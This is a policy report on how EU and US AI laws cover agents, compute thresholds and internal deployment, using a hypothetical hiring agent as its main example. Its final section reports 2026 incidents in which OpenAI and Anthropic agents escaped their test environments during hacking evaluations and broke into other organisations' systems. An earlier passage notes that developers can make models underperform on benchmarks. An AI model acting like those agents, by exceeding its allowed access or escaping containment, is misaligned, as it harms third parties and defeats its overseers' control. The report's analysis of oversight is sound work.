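The Act's other main category is the high-risk AI system. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for use in one of eight sensitive areas. Employment is one of these areas, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

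Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. A deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs, and suspend use if a serious risk appears. If it uses the system to make or help make decisions about people, it must tell them.

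None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. In the law's recitals, legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The postponement also enlarges an exemption for older products. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Agents whose makers often replace the underlying model may lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

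### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California can fine these large developers up to $1 million per violation.

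The duties under SB 53 extend to some of what an agent might do. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. The harm has to include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the duties apply only to companies that train a model with enough compute. A company with $5 billion in revenue that builds agents on other developers' models has none. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to publish release reports and report incidents, but doesn't need a framework.

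New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, and from January 2027 it will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Gardhouse and colleagues see both state laws as basing coverage less on the technology and more on the developer, and they warn that this may leave out capable agents from smaller companies. The shift is only partial, because the laws still apply a compute test alongside the revenue test.

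Some other state laws apply regardless of the model. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. A Texas law that took effect at the same time prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite self-harm or crime. If an AI hiring agent discriminated by accident, the employer using it could break the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

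Congress has not passed a counterpart to SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself cannot repeal those laws. The federal bank regulators' guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | General ability; as a rough test, over 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 |
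| EU, model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 |
| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original training compute | A model provider's duties, for the modification only | August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk system | Intended use in a sensitive area, or as a safety component | Risk management, documentation, logging, oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
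| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Release and incident reports; a risk framework for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |

### One agent and three companies

A hypothetical example shows how the EU rules divide duties among companies. Company A, an American developer, trains a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Europe. Company B builds a general office agent on A's model that can read email and documents, browse the web and send messages. Customer C, a logistics firm, connects the agent to its recruitment inbox and asks it to shortlist 20 of the 400 applications for a warehouse job.

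*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when company B builds an agent on company A's model, the law regulates both the model and the system. A provides a model with systemic risk, and the rules apply to A even though it is outside the EU. A must test the model with tools for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. These tests don't cover whether an agent ranks warehouse workers fairly. A must also tell B what the model can and cannot do.

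B has not trained a model, so it is the provider of an AI system and not of a model. Its duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what B writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a customer could use them for anything.

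The European Commission proposed an answer in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, B's agent is high-risk if B presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not help B if its advertisements show a recruiter using the product. The guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts, and there is disagreement about how far a provider's own description should determine whether its agent is high-risk.

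If B's materials do not rule out use in hiring, B is the provider of a high-risk system and C is its deployer. C cannot avoid this by having a manager approve the shortlist, because a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

If B consistently excludes hiring, its agent is not high-risk, but C may become the agent's provider. Article 25(1) makes a customer the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. C would then have to document and assess a product it did not build. It is unclear whether typing an instruction to the agent counts as changing its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

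| Company | If B's materials leave hiring open | If B consistently excludes hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tests the model for systemic risk and gives B information | The same |
| B | Provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of duties | Provider of an ordinary system, with few duties |
| C | Deployer: follows instructions, oversees the agent, informs applicants | Possibly the provider of a high-risk system |

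The EU amended Article 25(2) in 2026 to help companies in C's position. When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate with it, which includes handing over enough technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A company that refuses can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

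For a general office agent, this exception removes most of the new duty's benefit. If B has not excluded hiring, the draft guidelines already make B the provider of a high-risk system. If B has excluded it, B has probably also met the condition for refusing to help. The duty will matter more for narrower products, such as an expense checker whose maker never mentioned hiring.

B therefore has a financial reason to exclude hiring and let customers do as they like. It avoids most compliance costs and loses only the customers who insist on a product made for recruitment. Banks that sponsored conduits before 2007 had a similar incentive, because the wording of a guarantee determined how much capital they needed. B's incentive is weaker because it has to keep the exclusion consistent across all its marketing, which could reduce its sales.

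### The risk that nobody owns

Suppose C also connects the agent to a background-check service run by company D. The service returns the record of another person with the applicant's name. The agent drops the applicant from the list and sends a rejection.

A tested its model with tools, but never with D's service. B tested the agent before C connected D's service to it. C followed B's instructions and assigned a trained employee to oversee the agent. D supplies neither a model nor an AI system, so it has almost no duties under the Act. All four may have complied with the law, because it did not require any of them to test the combination that failed.

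If B's agent is high-risk, B's duty to manage foreseeable risks comes closest to filling the gap, because customers often connect new tools to agents and B can foresee this. But B cannot predict every tool or see how C has set the permissions. If B excludes hiring as a use of the agent, the duty may pass to C, the company that knows least about how the agent works. The duty does not apply to either company until December 2027.

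Nannini and colleagues note that a recruitment agent also comes under the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, and C remains subject to discrimination law. The rejected applicant may therefore have a claim against C. A successful claim would compensate the applicant but give A, B and D little reason to look for similar mistakes in advance.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem": several parties shape what an agent does, but none of them sees the whole risk or is fully responsible for it. They think the gap is widest for suppliers of tools. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. But in the example, C brought in D's service, so B has no agreement with D. Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence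 are also exempt from the requirement.

The same problem affects human oversight. B must design a high-risk agent so that people can understand, override and stop it. C must assign someone competent to watch the agent, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that C's duty to follow instructions does not clearly require C to set up complicated oversight mechanisms. They also find that A does not have to disclose enough about the model for B to design good mechanisms. C's employee may therefore be formally in charge of an agent that acts too fast for anyone to follow.

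Responsibilities are much clearer inside a single company. Signatories to the Code must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for this. No one has to divide these jobs among A, B, C and D, although A would have to divide them among its own staff.

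### Do the existing definitions cover agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues blame these gaps on "artifact-centric" regulation, meaning rules built around separate technical objects. The Act classifies a system by the use its provider intended, and a model mainly by its training compute. An agent can become riskier after both classifications are complete. If C lets the agent send rejections without approval, the risk to applicants rises, but no new duty follows because A's compute figure and B's sales material haven't changed.

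The European Commission says the Act already covers agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people cover agents, as do the transparency rules that began in August 2026. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also decide whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must take agentic use into account when they manage risk, and the Code sets out how.

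Critics accept much of this. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is how well the rules fit agents, not whether they apply. Nannini and colleagues see the lack of a legal definition of "agent" as a deliberate choice that spares legislators from rewriting the law whenever the technology changes.

The Commission's power to designate models can make up for a compute threshold that misses a capable model. Suppose A trained a smaller model, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that fell below the threshold but turned out to be unusually good at working alone for long periods. The Commission could still impose the heavier duties on A. It could not impose them on B for building an agent by giving an ordinary model powerful tools, because it can designate only models.

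Testing with scaffolding has a similar limit. If A's model can break into computer networks when it has the right tools, A has a good chance of finding out before release. But A cannot test every product its customers will build, and some of those products will use tools that do not exist yet. The Commission's reply is therefore strong for extreme dangers that depend mostly on the model's abilities, but much weaker for ordinary harms like C's mistaken rejection, which depend on how a customer sets up the agent.

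The Act may also be too strict for some agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. If they are right, some agents that learn from experience cannot lawfully be used for hiring or credit scoring once the rules apply. Their providers would have to limit the agents' learning or exclude those uses, which gives companies like B another reason to exclude them.

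The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract to evaluate how safe and secure agents are.

### Who enforces the rules?

In the example, the AI Office supervises A, while national market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of ordinary products, supervise B and C. If A had built the office agent itself, the AI Office would supervise A for both the model and the agent. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office this exclusive power in the Omnibus, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. C would still answer to its national authority, because the AI Office's power covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider.

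The division lets the AI Office specialise in models that companies across Europe use, and leaves local employers and products to the national authorities, which are closer to them. But an investigation into C's shortlist might depend on facts about A's model. If A had built the agent and a national authority suspected A of breaking the law, the authority could ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act, and an agent could process many applications in that time.

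Incident reporting is divided in the same way. A must report a serious incident to the AI Office, and B, if its agent is high-risk, must report to a national authority. Both duties depend on showing that the model or system caused the incident. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this is hard for agents, because harm can result from the interaction of a model, its tools and its settings. After the mistaken rejection, A and B could each reasonably conclude that its own product had worked as designed, and the incident might then go unreported.

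Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. Staffing could make this difficult. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, only some of whom enforce the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the unit responsible for AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR, a private organisation that tests models mainly for dangerous agentic abilities, employs about 30 people for that narrower task.

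Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff there at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but it doesn't specify an amount, and the funding is subject to the normal budget process.

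In its first major case involving agents, the Office began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts some research and testing before release.

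## How can an AI system gain capability without crossing a model threshold?

A training-compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to make a model. Developers can make an AI system more capable in at least six ways that can add little or nothing to that figure. They can train the model further on selected tasks, let it reason for longer, give it tools, run many copies of it, teach a small model to imitate a large one, or find methods that need less compute. EU rules count further training fairly well, but they count only part of the compute used for imitation and almost none of the rest.

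### Why did lawmakers choose training compute?

A language model gets most of its general ability from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, shows that prediction improved steadily with compute across 231 language models. Useful abilities are less closely tied to compute, which gives a rough forecast of average scores across many tasks and a poor one for any single task.

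Compute also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it in advance, since they have to reserve thousands of chips before a large run. Outsiders could check the figure against cloud-computing records. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) measure capability more directly, but nobody can run them until training is over, and a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on them.

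The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an imperfect proxy but prefer it because one number reflects both model size and the amount of training data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that pretraining needed so many scarce chips that only a few large companies could do it, and regulators could watch those companies. It warns that if developers found other routes to the same abilities, more companies would reach the frontier and regulators would struggle to know which ones mattered.

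Even supporters of compute thresholds want them used only for limited purposes. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), compute is too imperfect a measure of risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

### A model below the threshold

Two rules of thumb give the compute for a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

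Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more operations per parameter, because the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each one.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
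|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Most that another company can add without passing the one-third test | 2.7 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Running 1,000 copies for a day, at 10 million tokens each | 2 × 30 billion × 10 billion | 6 × 10^20 |
| Running the copies for a year | 365 × 6 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

The model used about a quarter of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The original developer could add more training compute than another company could before crossing a threshold. The original developer's later training counts as work on the same model, as Orrick explains, so the developer could use another 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP before reaching the systemic-risk threshold.

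No threshold counts the compute the thousand copies use. Counting it would change little here, since they would need more than twelve years to use as much compute as training did. The compute used on each task matters more. An answer of 500 tokens takes 3 × 10^13 FLOP. An agent that works through 5 million tokens on one problem uses ten thousand times as much, but the model's training compute is the same either way.

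### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding model, for example, can write thousands of programs and learn from which ones pass their tests.

Developers once used little compute after pretraining. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, about 20% of the compute went into later training. They think this later training improved reasoning by more than its share of the compute would suggest, though they caution that R1 is a single case.

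Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, has gone much further. It built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download. A Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). If that means a quarter of the compute, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the amount that would make it a model provider under the EU's one-third test. Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, also trained from Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85%.

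If Kimi K2.5 took as much compute to train as the 30-billion-parameter model in the example, Composer 2 would total about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Composer 2.5 about 1.8 × 10^25, both over the EU threshold. So a rule on cumulative training compute can cover reinforcement learning on this scale if the regulator learns of it. Cursor did not disclose which model it had started from until Kimi employees investigated.

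Smaller modifications are harder to cover with a threshold. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers report seeing fine-tuning quickly change what a model can do with far less than a third of the original compute. In a 2023 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic maths problems, using about 2% of its original training compute, and its score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68%. Erben and colleagues, who cite this result, add that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones across different subjects.

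The European Commission ultimately asks whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials could therefore decide that a much smaller modification had produced a new model, but a company cannot easily predict when they would.

The one-third test also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But the first company stayed below it and the second added less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test neither has the duties that come with systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

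Pretraining still matters when a model is later trained with reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code. More pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user can often limit how many tokens it uses for them. OpenAI's o1 models made this method prominent in 2024. It had worked poorly on earlier models and began to work well partly because of reinforcement learning.

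In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains". Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, one of the developers that model rules cover, and the rest work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In one of their examples from 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

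The comparison shows that a weaker model can catch up on some tests, but not how much DeepSeek gained from the extra tokens, because the two models differ in many other ways. Measuring that gain would require testing the same model on the same questions with a low and a high token budget.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with computation at run time. This hundredfold saving is far more than the DeepSeek comparison can support. Goemans and colleagues say only that run-time computation can replace training "within limits".

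A developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for longer reasoning on every task. If a company saves on training but then needs ten times as many tokens per answer, the cost of running a popular chatbot could soon use up the saving. Longer reasoning makes more sense for a few valuable tasks, such as searching a bank's software for a security flaw, and these include some of the most dangerous uses.

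Erben and colleagues exclude run-time reasoning from their proposed compute count because customers, not developers, would do much of it. They include it when a developer uses it to produce training material, since that compute goes into the model.

### Tools and scaffolding

With scaffolding, a coding model can search a code base, run a program, read the error message and try again. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans and colleagues note that several outside teams have since built systems that help find such flaws automatically. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own operations.

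These cases show that people who never trained a model can get dangerous abilities out of one. They are weaker evidence of how much the scaffolding contributed, because a success by the complete system doesn't separate the scaffolding's contribution from the model's. Measuring that would require having the same model search the same software with and without the tools.

Goemans and colleagues think that most products built on frontier models add little to what the models can do. Simple tools and prompting tricks help less as models improve, partly because everyone already uses them. Elaborate systems, in which a model works over many turns with extensive access to tools, may help more as models improve. If so, a developer's tests before release will miss more capability with each generation of models. Once someone has worked out a good scaffold, others can copy it with almost no effort.

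Researchers sometimes express such gains as an equivalent amount of training. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. In the example, a gain of that size would make 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP equivalent to 2.7 × 10^27, well above every threshold in force. But the conversion holds only for the tasks that the data helps with, so it would be a mistake to regulate a model as if it were a thousand times larger because it had become very good at one thing.

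Some of the benefit of scaffolding now comes through training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning with varied scaffolding. The compute for that training counts towards a threshold, although the scaffolding itself does not.

### Many copies working together

The simplest way to use many copies is to let each attempt the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

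1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that finds a flaw in a program 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens, 500 attempts with the 30-billion-parameter model would use 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The thousand copies in the table use that much in about seven minutes.

The formula overstates how well the method works, for two reasons. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so their failures are not independent, and none of the 500 copies can solve a problem that is beyond the model. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to make a program crash but hard when it is to write a sound legal opinion.

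Copies can also build on each other's work. In recursive self-aggregation, a model writes many candidate solutions, combines groups of them into better ones and repeats the process. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good laptop. With this method, it performed as well in a 2025 experiment as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, Goemans and colleagues report. However, the experiment compared different models, and its copies pooled answers to one question. A team of agents that divides up a long project also has to coordinate, and may lose some of the benefit.

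Goemans and colleagues expect large numbers of interacting agents to have collective abilities and failures that nobody can predict from tests of one model. For instance, if most agents run on one or two models, a small flaw could appear everywhere at once.

### Distillation into smaller models

Distillation lets a student model benefit from its teacher's training, which the student's developer may not have paid for. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 400 billion parameters. The teacher then writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on these solutions takes another 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

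Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count the compute used to write the solutions but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the student's total rises from 2.7 × 10^24 to about 2.8 × 10^24. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would be 5.3 × 10^25, about five times the EU threshold.

A developer can distill a model from a stronger "teacher" model and leave the teacher's training out of the compute count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers partly distilled it from the stronger R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left out the compute for R1. Casper and colleagues would count a teacher's training unless the teacher was already openly available. They report that the Commission's draft guidelines also counted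 teachers' training. The final guidelines no longer count it.

Under the final rule, developers who combine several models must count all the training behind models whose weights they average, but need not count the training of models they distil. KAT-Coder's developers trained five specialists and distilled them into one model, partly because merging weights had improved some skills at the expense of others. Read literally, the guidelines would leave the specialists' extra training out of the total, but would include it if the developers had averaged the five models' weights instead. What counts depends on the form of the combination, as it depended on the form of the guarantees that banks gave their conduits.

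### More efficient algorithms

Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those lawmakers meant it to cover.

KAT-Coder's developers thought the main obstacle to better coding agents was training infrastructure rather than model size. When a coding model practises, software called a sandbox runs its programs and reports whether they work. The developers found that about 16% of these reports were wrong and cut the rate to below 2%. This took engineering effort but did not require a larger model. KAT-Coder-V2.5 came second only to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in tests on whole software repositories, though that result reflects all the changes the developers made, not just the sandbox repair.

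Efficiency is the hardest of the six routes for a compute rule to deal with. Efficiency gains lower the recorded compute, and the European Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used for the research behind those gains, if that research contributed only through lessons people learned from it.

### What should count as training compute?

People who agree that a threshold should cover training still disagree about what compute to include in the total. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) concludes from the recitals of the EU's AI Act that fine-tuning probably does count there. The European Commission's later guidelines confirm this and answer several harder questions. Casper and colleagues start from the broader principle that all the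 compute a developer uses on the way to the final system should count.

| Compute spent on | European Commission, 2025 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count, except perhaps the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already open |
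| Failed experiments | Do not count if only their lessons survive | Discarded branches count; basic research is a grey area |
| Models that score answers during training | Do not count | Count |

Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 by having it play against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count of the learning alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate such games, because the games depend on the state of the model at that moment, but not the compute used to generate general-purpose data that could train other models equally well.

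The Commission's rule instead depends on whether the data is public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count all 100, unless it publishes the data. Publishing would therefore lower the count, but it would also give competitors the data. Casper and colleagues suggest preventing developers from lowering the count this way by including any data they themselves released within, say, the previous six months.

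The training compute of many new models is also ambiguous because they are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time. Training a model with those parameter counts on 15 trillion tokens would come to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the EU threshold, if the formula used every parameter, but 2.9 × 10^24, far below it, if the formula used only the active ones. The Commission offers this simple formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters. It generally counts the operations in each pass through the model, which supports the lower figure.

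Measurement adds a smaller uncertainty. A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from how long its chips ran, and across 23 models the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to use both and take the geometric mean. The Commission accepts either method, with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the more basic concern that the EU and American thresholds have relied on self-reported figures with no independent technical check.

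The guidelines only partly settle continual learning, in which a model keeps changing while people use it. When the original developer does the training, the Commission treats every later version as the same model and expects the developer to keep adding to the total training compute. A developer that trains its model a little each week will eventually reach the threshold, although Erben and colleagues point out that it may never make the single large commitment of chips that gives a regulator advance warning. If a customer does the training, the one-third test applies. If an agent learns by saving notes and reading them later, its parameters stay the same and there is no training compute to count. Most agents that improve with use today probably do so this way, because updating a model's parameters often makes it lose older skills.

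### The defence of compute thresholds

Erben and colleagues accept that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. They would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer inspection, not to find every model with a particular dangerous capability. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous, so the compute threshold does not have to cover it.

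Cursor's plans support the narrower claim. According to *Composer 2.5*, after two models that drew on Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had done well by modifying another company's model, but still wanted far more training compute once it could get it. If other ambitious developers make the same choice, a list of the largest training runs will continue to include most of the leading companies, even though it omits many capable agents.

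The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now too low to single out a small number of models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. By their figures, 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $7 million. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the current threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

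Raising the threshold would make the list of covered models more manageable but would leave more models outside it. On the assumptions used above, both Composer models would drop out. Growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so no single number can track both the leading developers and a fixed level of danger. The EU could reasonably set the threshold to track the leading developers, since compute is good at identifying them. It would then need to rely on designation to cover capable smaller models, and on rules about systems and uses to cover agents whose abilities come from tools, long reasoning or many copies.

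## Does oversight reach AI used or tested inside the company that built it?

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, before or instead of releasing it. The EU's rules on models generally start to apply when a provider places a model on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover internal deployment. California's SB 53 explicitly does. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

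### Models at work before release

The EU took the phrase "placing on the market" from product safety law. A faulty toaster can't harm a customer while it is still in the factory, so it makes sense for most of the rules to start when the manufacturer supplies it. But an AI model can do useful or harmful work before any customer has access to it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. A company can also keep a model for its own use permanently.

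Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and they use them to write code and help build the next generation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as AI speeds up the developers' own research. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July. If an agent running on it damages another company's servers in March, that company is harmed as much as if the model had already been on sale.

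The law may treat testing a model differently from using it internally. A company tests a model to find out what it can do, and uses it internally to get work done. Tests of dangerous abilities often run with the usual safeguards off, because the aim is to measure the most the model could do.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done this during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals of hacking tasks for the test. On 28 July OpenAI added that it had never intended to release the prototype and had deactivated it.

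The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database and several hundred rows of live data. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

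Anthropic began its search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, Anthropic also temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes.

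OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had seen models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also described several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

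By the end of August, its first month with enforcement powers, the European Commission had sent more than 30 providers requests for information about systemic risk, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Commission reports that its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

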